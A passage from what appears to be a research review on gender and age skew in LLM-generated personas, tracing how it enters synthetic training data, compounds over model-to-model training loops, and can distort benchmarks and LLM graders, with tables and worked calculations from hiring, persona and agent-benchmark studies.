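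The training examples contain no obvious reason for the shift. In the data for the first stage, words referring to women are 7.7% more common than words referring to men, but mentions of the 15 occupations are mostly male. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither figure explains the shift. However, these counts cover all kinds of text, and the few examples with an invented worker may matter more than the rest, as with the lighthouse stories.

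### Deliberate correction and talking animals

Chen and colleagues also suggest that developers may have overcorrected for a historical shortage of women. This is plausible, but no audit has found an instruction or training target that would confirm it. Brzozowski and Chung similarly call the decline of the names Claude used most "active" suppression, but their data would look the same if a routine change in the training data had caused it.

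Stories about animals are evidence against a general preference for female characters. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six models to continue a line in which a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit says it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store. They classified the 23,800 stories by the pronouns used for the animal and compared them with 1,327 replies from people. The last column of the table leaves out stories that gave the animal no gender.

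| Author | No gender or neutral | Male | Female | Female among gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

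GPT-4o writes mostly about women when the main character has a job, but almost never makes a talking animal female. OLMo 3 also writes few female animals, mainly because it seldom gives animals a gender. When it does, the share of females is close to the share in stories written by people. In the other five models, male animals greatly outnumber female ones.

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers use neutral language to avoid gender bias. *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026) quotes Walsh as saying that because most of the models are proprietary, "we can only poke at them from the outside". Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers not to have added safeguards for them, so their explanation requires a safeguard meant for people to carry over to animals. A simpler explanation for much of the neutrality may be that English speakers often call an animal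 "it". Nearly half of the people in the survey also gave the animal no gender.

The male majority probably comes from children's books. According to the University of Washington (2026), an earlier analysis of 300 popular titles found that most of the common animals were usually male, except cats, ducks and birds. The animal prompt also, unlike Chen and colleagues' prompt, doesn't ask for a name, so favourite names such as Elena have little chance to influence the result. A developer's correction that applied only to stories about jobs could explain both sets of results, but so could different patterns learned from different kinds of text.

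### Detailed personas still converge

Specifying who each person is stops a model from choosing the same name and gender every time, but the people may still behave alike. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,144 profiles with 26 attributes each, including age, gender, country and hobbies. Eight models then answered a personality questionnaire and a set of moral questions as these people, and wrote free-form introductions in their voices.

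To measure variety, the researchers placed 2,058 real Americans in a space defined by their questionnaire answers, then checked how many had at least one generated persona nearby. The share ranged from 6% to 80% across the models, and increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did not close the gap. Seven of the eight models also produced more tightly clustered answers than the real respondents. Part of the mismatch could come from the profiles, which combined attributes from many countries and did not copy the American sample.

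Further training on playing characters made the problem worse, lowering the share from 47% to 16% in a Llama model and from 64% to 56% in a Qwen model. All the models had already gone through post-training, so the experiment cannot show how varied their base versions would have been. Xiao and colleagues left out base models because these do not reliably follow instructions to play a persona.

The self-introductions mentioned gender in 89% of cases and country in 86%, but age in only 30% and social class in 23%. People often leave out their age when they introduce themselves, so the omission is not necessarily a failure. But it means a balanced mix of ages in the profiles can be nearly invisible in the text a model writes from them.

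## How does skew in personas pass into training data?

Text that a language model writes from personas can pass their skew to a model trained on it. But much of the information about gender and age is lost in the process, and some is added only when the model writes the text. There is direct evidence that a default expert can pass from one model to another. There is also evidence that training on generated biographies makes models treat men and women in the same job more unequally, but which gender benefits depends on the model.

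### From persona to training example

Persona-driven data synthesis uses many personas to vary training text. Adding "a moving company driver" to one request for a maths problem and "a chemical kinetics researcher" to another changes what the problems are about.

Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) introduced Persona Hub, the best-known collection of personas for creating synthetic data, in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. They showed a language model web pages and asked it who would be likely to read, write or like each one. To reach people who rarely appear online, they then asked it who was close to each of these people. A children's nurse, for example, could lead to a young patient. They ran six rounds of this step and, after removing near-duplicates, had 1,015,863,523 personas.

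The table follows their moving company driver through a typical pipeline.

| Step | Example | What happens to gender and age |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A moving company driver | Usually not stated |
| Prompt | Create a maths problem with this persona | Same as in the persona |
| Generated text | John has to deliver furniture to three places; will he need to refuel? | The model may add a gender or leave the person out |
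| Answer | No, because he drives 200 miles and has fuel for 300 | Often lost, though a name or pronoun may remain |
| Filter | Is the answer correct? Is the problem a duplicate? | Not checked, but the mix can change by accident |
| Fine-tuned model | Learns from the remaining examples | Can pick up names, pronouns and wording |

The public release of Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024) contains 200,000 persona descriptions, each one or two sentences long, with no fields for gender or age. Of the first 100, ten indicate the person's gender through a pronoun, a name or a word such as "father". Seven of the ten describe men, including an IT project manager and a construction worker, and the other three describe a housewife, an actress and a mother. None of the 100 gives an age in years, and only six indicate age roughly, with words such as "young" or "retired". This is a small sample, and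 the start of the file may not be typical.

When a description states a gender, the model may have guessed it. In two examples from Ge and colleagues, the model calls the likely reader of a passage on linear algebra "she" and the likely reader of a passage on superconductors "he", although neither passage mentions a reader.

More often, gender enters when the model writes the training text. Ge and colleagues show three maths problems written for the same linguist, whose description gives no gender. The model calls the linguist "she" in two of them, one about a Dr. Smith and the other about a Dr. Elena. The third, an olympiad problem, is about a community of *n* linguists and mentions no individual. The driver is named John in one problem but isn't mentioned in a request for instructions on moving a piano. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the model makes linguists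 women or drivers men.

Ge and colleagues removed duplicate descriptions when most of the personas had no names. This order matters because of name priors, the tendency of language models to reuse a few names. Two descriptions can differ enough to pass the duplicate check, and a model can still name both personas Dr. Elena. The researchers found that the finished maths problems resembled each other less than the personas did, but they did not count names or genders.

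If a persona is a driver called John, a maths question based on it may name him while the answer contains only numbers. Developers often train chat models only on the answers, so the next model is given John's name in the question but isn't trained to generate it. If they train on the whole text, the model also learns to write questions about drivers called John.

Ge and colleagues further trained an existing model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2, on 1.07 million generated problems. The model then solved 64.9% of the problems in MATH, a standard test of competition mathematics. They did not test whether it had also learned anything about who does which job.

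A filter for correct answers can change the gender mix even though it doesn't use gender. If it accepted 90% of the problems about men and 80% of those about women, a set that began evenly split would end up 53% male.

Newer tools make such changes easier to trace. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA software in which users define each attribute as a column and can draw its values from a chosen distribution. Automatic checks then separate accepted records from rejected ones, so a developer can compare the ages and genders of the two groups. NVIDIA used this software to make *Nemotron-Personas-USA*, a set of personas that follows US census figures.

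However, a column affects the text only if a prompt refers to it. If the prompt for a maths problem uses only the job title, the model assigns a gender again, regardless of what the gender column contains. Other pipelines keep the whole persona. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out long monitoring tasks, uses the same 100 personas, including their demographic details, in ten simulated applications, so any skew among them would appear in all ten.

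### Half women overall, but divided by role

Counting the women in a finished data set can miss skew completely. Take an invented set with two equally common roles, in which women are 20% of the people in the first role and 80% of those in the second. Half of all the people are women. To find how much information gender carries about role, subtract the average gender entropy within the roles from the gender entropy of the whole set:

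$$I = H(0.5) - \frac{H(0.2) + H(0.8)}{2} = 1 - 0.72 = 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

Now suppose a model makes everyone in the first role a man and everyone in the second a woman. Half of the people are still women, but the entropy of gender within each role is zero, so gender carries 1 bit of information about role, the maximum for two equally common roles.

| Women in first role | Women in second role | Women overall | Information about role (bits) | Roles guessed correctly from gender alone |
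|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 0.28 | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.53 | 90% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 50% |

The set in the bottom row has too many women overall but no link between gender and role. It would fail a check for overall parity, which the completely segregated set would pass.

A model trained to recognise roles from the segregated set can get every answer right using only gender, so it may learn little about what people in each role do. If it still uses only gender when tested on people from the original roles, it will be wrong about every woman in the role that is 20% women and every man in the role that is 80% women, a fifth of the total. Deleting names and pronouns would weaken this shortcut but might not remove it, since the wording of real résumés also reveals gender.

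### One expert in five unrelated subjects

The most direct evidence of transfer concerns a default name. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) examined models that other researchers had fine-tuned on documents written by Claude. The documents contained deliberately false claims about five subjects, such as cake baking and Roman concrete. Each of the four models, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters, had a separate version for each subject.

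To find out what the models had absorbed, Brzozowski and colleagues had them continue a nearly empty text, such as the single word "The". They compared each fine-tuned model with its earlier version and exaggerated the difference. At their standard setting, and leaving aside a rule that excludes very unlikely tokens, the probability of the next token is

$$p \propto \frac{p_{\text{after}}^2}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

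A name whose probability rose from 1% to 10% would therefore get ten times the weight of a name whose probability stayed at 10%.

The models wrote about a Dr. Elena Rodriguez in all five subjects, even though the openings didn't mention an expert. The table compares how often she appears in the training documents and in the 200 texts the researchers generated for each subject.

| Subject | Training documents that name her | Generated texts that name her |
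|---|---|---|
| Approval of a drug | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Comments in computer code | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Abortion vote in Kansas | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

The name Dr. Rodriguez likely came from Claude, since Brzozowski and Chung later found it in about one in six of Claude Opus 4's replies about a single expert. It seems to appear less often in documents where another name is common. It is rarest in the texts about Roman concrete, where 98.9% of the training documents name an invented Dr. Marina Castelletti.

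These results show that a default person passes into training data, rather than occupational stereotypes. The documents make the same woman, Dr. Rodriguez, a baking researcher, the chair of a drug committee, a chief technology officer, a political communication researcher and a materials chemist. If she were every expert in the documents, gender would not vary with job. Training on such text could make a model's experts more likely to be women overall, but it would not teach the model to associate some jobs with women and others with men.

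The percentages also overstate what an ordinary user would see, because the method amplifies the effect of fine-tuning and bypasses the usual chat format. Each model had trained on a single subject, and Dr. Rodriguez appeared in up to 56% of the documents. Any one name would be rarer in a large mixed data set, and its effect would presumably be weaker.

The cake result remains unexplained. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that a different version of Claude may have added her at a later stage of document production, which their count would have missed, but they could not check this. Training on text full of experts may also have made the models fall back on a name they already favoured. This second explanation could also explain part of the result in the other four subjects, and repeating the training with her name replaced in every document would test it.

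### Training on generated biographies

Whether stereotypes transfer is a separate question that requires comparing models trained on data about real people with models trained on data about invented ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They use "bias inheritance" to mean that a model takes on, and may amplify, the biases in generated training data.

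They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on sets of 3,600 biographies. Llama had written 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the biographies, depending on the set, and the rest came from Bias in Bios, a collection of real biographies labeled by profession and gender. Each fine-tuned model then had to identify the professions of 1,800 other real people, half of them women, recommend salaries, and choose candidates from lists of eight names.

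Adding generated biographies made the model better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. This happened whatever the share of generated text and with every type of prompt used to generate it. Recommended salaries rose for both genders, but with nearly all the prompts they rose more for men.

A shortage of women in the generated biographies does not explain why the model became worse at recognising women's professions. When the prompt left gender open, Llama wrote mostly about women in five of the six professions, including professors and software engineers. Only the architects were mostly men. The invented women may have resembled real women in these jobs less closely than the invented men resembled real men, but the experiment does not isolate this explanation.

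A larger experiment with GPT-4o mini had the opposite result. Li and colleagues started with 89,600 real biographies from seven professions, split equally between men and women, and replaced half of them with generated ones. After training, the model recommended higher salaries for women and lower ones for men, and chose women more often in the hiring task. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o mini's earlier post-training had made it favour women and that the generated text strengthened this tendency. The two experiments also used different professions and amounts of data, so the model may not be the only reason their results differ.

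Li and colleagues tried three remedies, and none worked in every setting:

- A warning before each generated text that it might be biased worked best for simple tasks.
- Masking words that reveal a person's group helped mainly when only 5% of the training text was generated.
- An extra training objective that brought the model's internal representations of real and generated text closer together helped more with identifying professions than with hiring.

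Masking may fail at higher shares because other wording still carries the bias.

### When each model trains the next

If the new model generates the next training set, the exaggeration can compound. In the previous section's example of squared probabilities, a job held by 80% men became 94% men in the model's output. A second model that trains only on this output and exaggerates it in the same way generates 99.6% men.

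Real data limits how much the skew builds up. If half of every training set consists of new real people, men's share of the training data settles at about 89%, though nearly 99% of the personas the models generate are still men. If nine-tenths of the data is real, those shares are about 82% and 95%. The loop then adds very little to the skew, but each model still exaggerates the skew in its training data.

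*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion through a more general mathematical analysis. It finds that a loop is more stable when people supply a larger share of the data and when each model accurately reproduces the proportions in its training data, which modal generation does not do.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran a loop of this kind with Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model. They first trained it on 27,752 real biographies from Bias in Bios, divided equally among 28 professions, and then on generated ones for five rounds. The model generated biographies either by completing real ones from their first 30 tokens or by writing new ones after seeing three real examples from the same profession. For each method, they tried both training the same model further each round and restarting from an earlier model.

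After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The researchers measured the equal-opportunity gap, which for a single profession is

$$EO = (\text{share of men recognised}) - (\text{share of women recognised})$$

They then combined the gaps for all 28 professions into one score. A higher score means a larger difference between men and women, in either direction.

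| Generated text and training method | Score after real biographies | After round 1 | Highest score | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed biographies, same model continued | 13.18 | 15.84 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| New biographies, same model continued | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 13.45 |
| Completed biographies, restarted each round | 13.18 | 17.51 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| New biographies, restarted each round | 13.18 | 16.39 | 19.66 | 18.90 |

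The practical size of these gaps is uncertain. The paper describes the score as an average of squared differences, which would make 13.18 a typical difference of 3.6 percentage points and 20.37 one of 4.5. But researchers often take the square root of this average. If the paper did so, the scores are already in percentage points and the gaps are much larger.

One round of generated text raised the score in all four cases, so the problem is not limited to long loops. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting weakens the effect. It did for the completed biographies, but with new biographies the highest score was slightly higher after restarting (19.66) than without it (18.82).

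The model's accuracy fell from 79% in round 2 to 72% in round 5, and a model that makes more mistakes about everyone can have a smaller gap between groups. The fall to 13.45 in the second row therefore does not mean that the model had become fairer in a useful sense.

Each completed biography began with 30 tokens from a real person's biography. Those tokens would often include a pronoun, so the numbers of men and women in each profession probably changed little, but the score still rose. This suggests that skew can pass into training data through what biographies say about men and women, even when the gender mix stays the same.

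When the researchers kept training the same model on completed biographies, the gaps also widened in line with gender stereotypes. The model was increasingly better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and male professors than female ones. Its results for software engineers, personal trainers and interior designers shifted similarly.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that unfairness appears before a general decline in ability. The first round supports this for the same version, since the gap grew while the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed at 42%. But the gap grew most in round 4, by which time the MMLU score had fallen to 34%, so some of the later increase could be part of a general decline. The initial training on real biographies may also have contributed, because it had already raised the gap score from 10.32 to 13.18.

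Li and colleagues also repeated their experiment over several rounds, each using a mix of half generated biographies and half new real ones. The real data did not stop the salary gap from growing, and accuracy eventually fell for both men and women. A larger share of real data might have worked better, but they did not vary the share in this part of the study.

Neither study tested whether filtering would help. Filtering could correct a moderately wrong mix, but it would discard many records when one gender is rare. If a model generates 95% men for a role that should have 80%, reaching the target means discarding three-quarters of the records. If the model generates no women for the role, filtering can't correct the mix.

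## When does skew in personas distort a benchmark or evaluation?

Skew in personas changes a test score only when the mix of genders or ages differs from the intended one and the tested model or its grader (often another language model) responds to a persona's gender or age. The first condition is common. The second holds for many models when they screen job applicants, and almost by definition in simulated opinion surveys. Skew probably matters little in benchmarks where an agent finds facts in a company's files.

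Suppose a model scores $S_m$ on tasks with male personas and $S_w$ on the same tasks with female ones. If the intended share of women is $b$ and the actual share is $p$, the skew changes the model's score by

$$\Delta S = (p - b)(S_w - S_m)$$

Skew in personas changes a model's average score only if the model performs differently across the groups that are over- or underrepresented. For example, 85% of the software developer personas generated by Gemini 2.5 are women, compared with 20% of developers in the workforce. If a tested model scores two points higher with female developers than with male ones, using Gemini's personas raises its average score by 1.3 points compared with personas that match the workforce. If it does equally well with both, its score would be the same even if all the personas were women.

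Age skew can also change a task for a model with no prejudice about age. In one task in the agent benchmark GAIA2, the agent must update every contact "aged 24 or younger". If the contacts were GPT-4o's ten personas, whose ages ran from 27 to 50, the agent would have nothing to update, and the task would become easier, or at least different.

### How workplace benchmarks make their people

A workplace benchmark puts an AI agent into a simulated company and scores its work. The builders often use a language model to create the company's employees.

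| Benchmark | Simulated people | Are gender and age specified? |
|---|---|---|
| DRBench | Employees of three companies | The prompt's wording mentions neither |
| HERB | 530 employees of a software company | The example records have neither |
| CRMArena-Pro | Staff, customers and simulated users | The example user persona has neither |
| SentinelBench | 100 people shared by ten applications | Both have their own field |
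| TheAgentCompany | Colleagues at a small software company | The staff list gives both |

*DRBench* (2025) tests whether agents can answer business questions using the web and a company's own files. Its builders used models such as Llama 3.1 to invent staff for a supermarket chain, a virtual healthcare company and an electric car maker. They prompted for "diverse employee personas" but described diversity only in terms of role and seniority. A model could therefore give most of the engineers men's names, or women's, and still follow the instructions. Human experts then refined the personas.

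Skew among these employees would probably have little effect on the main score, which measures how many planted facts appear in the agent's report. One such fact is that 85% of the supermarket's high-risk food suppliers comply with a safety rule, which is the same regardless of who sent the email containing it. The grader is given only the report's claims and the fact to look for, so a persona could affect the grading only if the agent included a name in a claim.

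Skew could also distort the benchmark less directly, through the prompts that generate its tasks. The builders put the persona's name, role and responsibilities into the prompt that generates the research question, and the persona's description into the prompts that generate emails and slides. If the model writes harder questions for a Jason than for a Joanna, skew would change the tasks. Human annotators chose and edited the questions, which should limit this effect.

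In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to build HERB, a benchmark for searching company records. Each employee in HERB has an ID, a name, a role and a location. The paper prints part of one team, with one named person for each of ten roles. The table below is an informal count of those ten names, and its last column gives each person's gender as guessed from their first name.

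| Role | Name | Likely gender |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president of engineering | Hannah Taylor | Woman |
| Engineering lead | David Williams | Man |
| Software engineer | Ian Davis | Man |
| Quality assurance specialist | George Taylor | Man |
| Technical architect | Alice Taylor | Woman |
| Product manager | Fiona Brown | Woman |
| User-experience researcher | Julia Jones | Woman |
| Marketing research analyst | Alice Martinez | Woman |
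| Marketing manager | Charlie Martinez | Unclear |
| Chief product officer | Bob Williams | Man |

Five personas are probably women and four are probably men. The engineering and technical roles have two women and three men, which is unremarkable for such a small group.

These ten people and the 17 in a sample meeting transcript share only nine first names, which begin with A, B, C, D, F, G, H, I and J, and ten surnames, all common in the United States. It looks as if a program combined names from two short lists, rather than a model choosing a name to suit each role. If so, gender should be unrelated to role in HERB, apart from chance.

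The short name lists do make the benchmark harder. If they contain every name used, about six employees share each full name, and the sample meeting has two people called Alice Taylor and two called Fiona Martinez. Choubey and colleagues allowed duplicates on purpose, to imitate real companies. Of the 815 answerable questions, 260 require information about employees, usually their IDs, so an agent can find the right name and still return the wrong person. A model that reuses names when generating personas could make a search benchmark harder in the same way, even if gender has no effect on the model being tested.

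Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025), in *CRMArena-Pro*, simulated the sales and customer service records of two companies, also with GPT-4o. In some tests another model plays the user, with a randomly chosen persona. The paper's one example of a persona describes only a working style, "quality-focused, maintaining high standards in all work". The researchers inspected the data by hand and found no discernible demographic bias, but give no counts. One of the two companies has 54,569 records, and a person could easily read many of them without noticing if most of the sales managers were men.

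Most of the tasks leave little room for gender to matter. To assign a customer's complaint, for example, the agent finds the employee who has closed the most similar cases. Lead qualification involves more judgement, because the agent reads transcripts of calls with a potential customer and decides whether they have the budget, authority, need and timeline to buy. A model that was less likely to recognise a woman's authority to buy would make more mistakes when the customer was a woman. Huang and colleagues did not test for this.

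*SentinelBench* has the most detailed personas, with fields for gender, age and race. However, in all 100 tasks the agent works for Chris Taylor, a 29-year-old white man who is a product associate in San Francisco. If a model were more careful or patient on behalf of a young man, this would affect every task equally, and nobody could detect it from the results, even if the other 99 personas were perfectly balanced.

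Even so, a large effect seems unlikely in this benchmark. The tasks include watching a share price and waiting for an email, and for many of them a database query decides whether the agent succeeded, so a grader's opinion of Chris can't affect those results.

### Is it the job or the gender?

Skew can also make it hard to tell why a model treats some people better than others. Suppose employees in a benchmark ask an agent for access to files, and all the engineers are men and all the HR staff are women. If the agent grants 90% of the engineers' requests and 60% of HR's, researchers can't tell from those results whether the gap is due to gender, job or both.

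The agent may trust engineers more than HR staff, or men more than women. The data cannot separate these explanations, because role and gender always vary together. This is confounding. In a simple model of the results,

$$\text{share granted} = a + r \times \text{engineer} + g \times \text{man}$$

where "engineer" and "man" are each 1 or 0. Every engineer is a man and every HR worker is a woman, so the data reveal only that $r + g$ is 30 percentage points. The whole gap could come from role, or the whole gap from gender. The agent could even favour women by 10 points and engineers by 40. Collecting a million more requests from the same staff would not help.

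A few exceptions make it possible to separate the effects of role and gender, but doing so takes more requests. If 90% of the engineers are men and 90% of the HR staff are women, the correlation between role and gender is 0.8. Estimating the effect of gender then takes $1/(1 - 0.8^2)$, or about 2.8, times as many requests as it would with an even split in both jobs. With 99% men and 99% women, it takes about 25 times as many. GPT-4's top-1 share for a typical occupation is 0.99, so an evaluation that used GPT-4 to generate the company's employees would need roughly that many.

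A counterfactual swap solves the problem. The researcher repeats each request after changing only the employee's gender, usually by changing the name and pronouns. The table shows three possible results.

| What the agent responds to | Engineers as men | Engineers as women | HR staff as men | HR staff as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Gender only | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
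| Role, and whether the gender is typical for it | 90% | 75% | 45% | 60% |

The original benchmark contains only the "engineers as men" and "HR staff as women" columns, whose values are the same in all three rows. Swapping the genders adds the other two columns. In the bottom row, men have a 15-point advantage in engineering and a 15-point disadvantage in HR, so averaging over both jobs would show no gender gap.

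When swapping a persona's gender, researchers should use several matched names for each gender, as Guilbeault and colleagues did. They should also repeat some requests unchanged, because a model's answers can vary from one run to the next.

Age is harder to swap. Changing only the birth date from 1995 to 1965 may leave a 60-year-old who graduated eight years ago. Changing the graduation date and work history as well makes the profile consistent, but it also gives the older person more experience. One solution is to give both versions the same ten most recent years of work and leave out anything earlier.

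### Do models respond to gender?

Most of the direct evidence comes from hiring. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs suited to the profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. Rozado showed each pair twice, with the names swapped the second time, so that neither gender had the better CV overall. All 22 models chose the CV with the woman's name more often.

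Many of the models also tended to choose whichever candidate came first, which can look like a gender preference. If a benchmark always lists the woman first, a model that picks the first candidate 60% of the time will appear to favour women by 60 to 40. Researchers therefore have to vary the order of the candidates as well as their names.

When Rozado asked the models to rate one CV at a time, women scored only negligibly higher. Even a very weak preference can decide the choice between two CVs that are about equally good, but it may barely move a score out of ten. So graders that compare two answers are probably more sensitive to gender than graders that score each answer separately, particularly when the answers are close in quality.

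*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* compared the models' yes-or-no decisions about male and female applicants. The gap below is the acceptance rate for men minus the rate for women.

| Model | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −5.80 |

Of the 13 models in the audit, ten significantly favour women, only GPT-3.5 Turbo significantly favours men, and the gaps for GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are compatible with zero. Whether the second condition holds therefore depends heavily on the model. The same skewed set of applicants could noticeably change Claude 3 Haiku's acceptance rate but leave Gemini 2.5 Flash's unchanged.

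A net gap can also understate how many individual decisions change. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,750 pairs of decisions favoured the man and 827 favoured the woman. With a gap of 1.92 points, these counts imply about 48,000 pairs in total, so the two decisions differed in about 5% of pairs. Some of those differences may be random, but a benchmark that reports only the net gap would miss any real differences that cancel out.

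Effects seem to be smaller outside hiring. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2025), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI studied how ChatGPT's answers to the same request depended on the user's name. They found no difference in the overall quality of answers to users with typically female and typically male names. Answers to users with typically female names used friendlier and simpler language slightly more often. When users asked for a story, the main character tended to have the gender suggested by the user's name.

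A slightly friendlier tone from the tested model would not change its score on a benchmark that checks whether answers are correct. Skew in personas is a bigger concern for creative writing benchmarks. If the simulated users are mostly women, the tested model may write more stories about women, and researchers could mistake this for the model's own default.

There is much less evidence about age. In Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o mini gave slightly higher scores to older applicants, who usually had more experience.

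### Gaps that average near zero

*Automating inequality?*, a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, examined gender at two stages of hiring. Six models wrote résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random, and models then evaluated the résumés. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) reports that biases accumulated from the writing of the résumé to the shortlist.

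The main experiment produced 35,280 résumés, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). Averaged over all of them, men's and women's screening scores were nearly equal, but women were at a disadvantage in some mostly male occupations and at an advantage in some mostly female ones. Suggested salaries also differed by occupation.

These findings are compatible because gaps in individual jobs can cancel out in the average. If women score four points lower than men as engineers and four points higher as HR managers, the average gap is zero. The average also depends on which jobs the researchers include. With two engineering jobs for every HR job, women would score 1.3 points lower than men on average with the same model.

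Some gaps within occupations could be due to chance. If the résumés were spread evenly, there were 60 for each occupation and model, or about 30 per gender. Even if gender had no effect, about five of the 98 occupations would show a statistically significant gap at the usual 5% level. A list of individual occupations with large gaps is therefore weak evidence. A consistent relationship between the gap and the share of women in the occupation would be much stronger evidence, because chance gaps would not tend to favour women in nursing and men in construction.

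This pattern has an awkward consequence for benchmarks with modal personas. Suppose women are 15% of engineers and 75% of HR managers in the workforce, and the persona generator makes every engineer a man and every HR manager a woman. With the gaps of four points from the example above, the formula for each job gives

$$\Delta S_{\text{engineers}} = (0 - 0.15)(-4) = +0.6$$

$$\Delta S_{\text{HR}} = (1 - 0.75)(+4) = +1.0$$

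The average score across the two jobs rises by 0.8 points, even though the average gender gap is zero, because the persona set leaves out the female engineers and male HR managers whom the model marks down. Without them, the benchmark can no longer show the four-point penalty, which is a much more serious problem for a fairness check than the 0.8-point rise.

### Removing names is not enough

Removing names and pronouns would not reliably stop a model from responding to gender, because the wording of generated résumés, like that of real ones, also reveals it. In the PNAS study, a classifier still identified the résumés' assigned gender with 81% accuracy after the researchers had removed direct references to it, according to Bot Mutiny.

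*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* found the same for German résumés. Gender was strongly recoverable from the text of every model family, despite anonymisation and gender-neutral wording. Ethnicity was much harder to recover, with classifier accuracy of 52.1% for Gemini and essentially at chance level for ChatGPT. The gender classifier relied partly on *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a skilled worker. A neutral word can reveal gender if, for example, it replaces a gendered job title more often in women's résumés than in men's.

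A classifier trained to predict gender may rely on cues that a grader does not use, so 81% accuracy does not prove that hidden signals affect the scores.

Names and wording can both signal gender, so there are two ways to swap the gender of a persona. Changing only the name in a finished résumé measures how the evaluating model responds to the name, which is the test a benchmark builder needs to find out whether a grader is biased. Having a model write a new résumé for the other gender measures the combined effect of the name and the new wording. This second test is needed to find out what would happen with a different persona set, because the model would write different biographies for those personas.

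The way a benchmark indicates gender can also affect its results. In the PNAS study, stating the applicant's gender and implying it with a name did not always have the same effect. Rozado found that adding a gender field to the CVs strengthened the preference for women. Results from HERB, which indicates gender only through names, may therefore not carry over to a benchmark with a gender field.

### When the personas are the measurement

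Companies and social scientists also use personas as simulated survey respondents. The second condition is almost always met here, because the personas are supposed to answer differently from one another. If 60% of women and 40% of men like a product, its approval is 50% in a balanced sample but 56% in a persona set that is 80% women.

A researcher can correct this by giving each man's answer four times the weight of each woman's. Like filtering, this works only if the set contains enough men.

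Personas that match the population in age and gender may still give unrepresentative answers. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen, Namkoong and colleagues (2025) simulated US elections and opinion surveys. They took basic attributes such as age and gender from census data and had language models add further details. The more details the models added, the further left the simulated opinions moved. With the most detailed personas, the Democratic candidate won every state in some simulations of the 2024 presidential election.

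The skew in this experiment came from the biographies. The simulated population could have the right number of 60-year-old men and still lack 60-year-old men with typical opinions. The experiment therefore shows a limit to what correcting the gender and age mix can achieve, though it doesn't measure the effect of a wrong mix. A survey that used corrected personas would still need to be checked against real people's answers.

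### Could skew change which model wins?

Neither Choubey et al. nor Huang et al. report rerunning their benchmarks with a different mix of genders or ages. The hiring studies measure how each model responds to gender, but they do not test whether a skewed set of applicants changes the order of models in a benchmark. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence that persona skew has changed a ranking, but the size of the possible effect can still be estimated.

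Skew that affects all models equally leaves their order unchanged. Suppose model A leads model B by some margin when the personas have the intended mix, and let $g = S_w - S_m$ for each model. B overtakes A if

$$(p - b)(g_B - g_A) > \text{A's lead}$$

The gaps from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* give a rough estimate of how much the gender mix of applicants can shift scores. Suppose every applicant in a test is qualified, so the correct answer is always yes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leads Claude 3 Haiku by one point when half the applicants are women. Raising the share of women to 85% would add about two points to Claude's score and almost none to Gemini's, putting Claude one point ahead even though neither model has changed.

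This is close to a worst case, because Claude 3 Haiku has the largest gap in the audit and the example assumes that accepting more women is always right. If half the applicants were unqualified, a model more willing to accept women would gain points on the qualified women and lose them on the unqualified ones, so its accuracy might hardly change even though it treated men and women differently.

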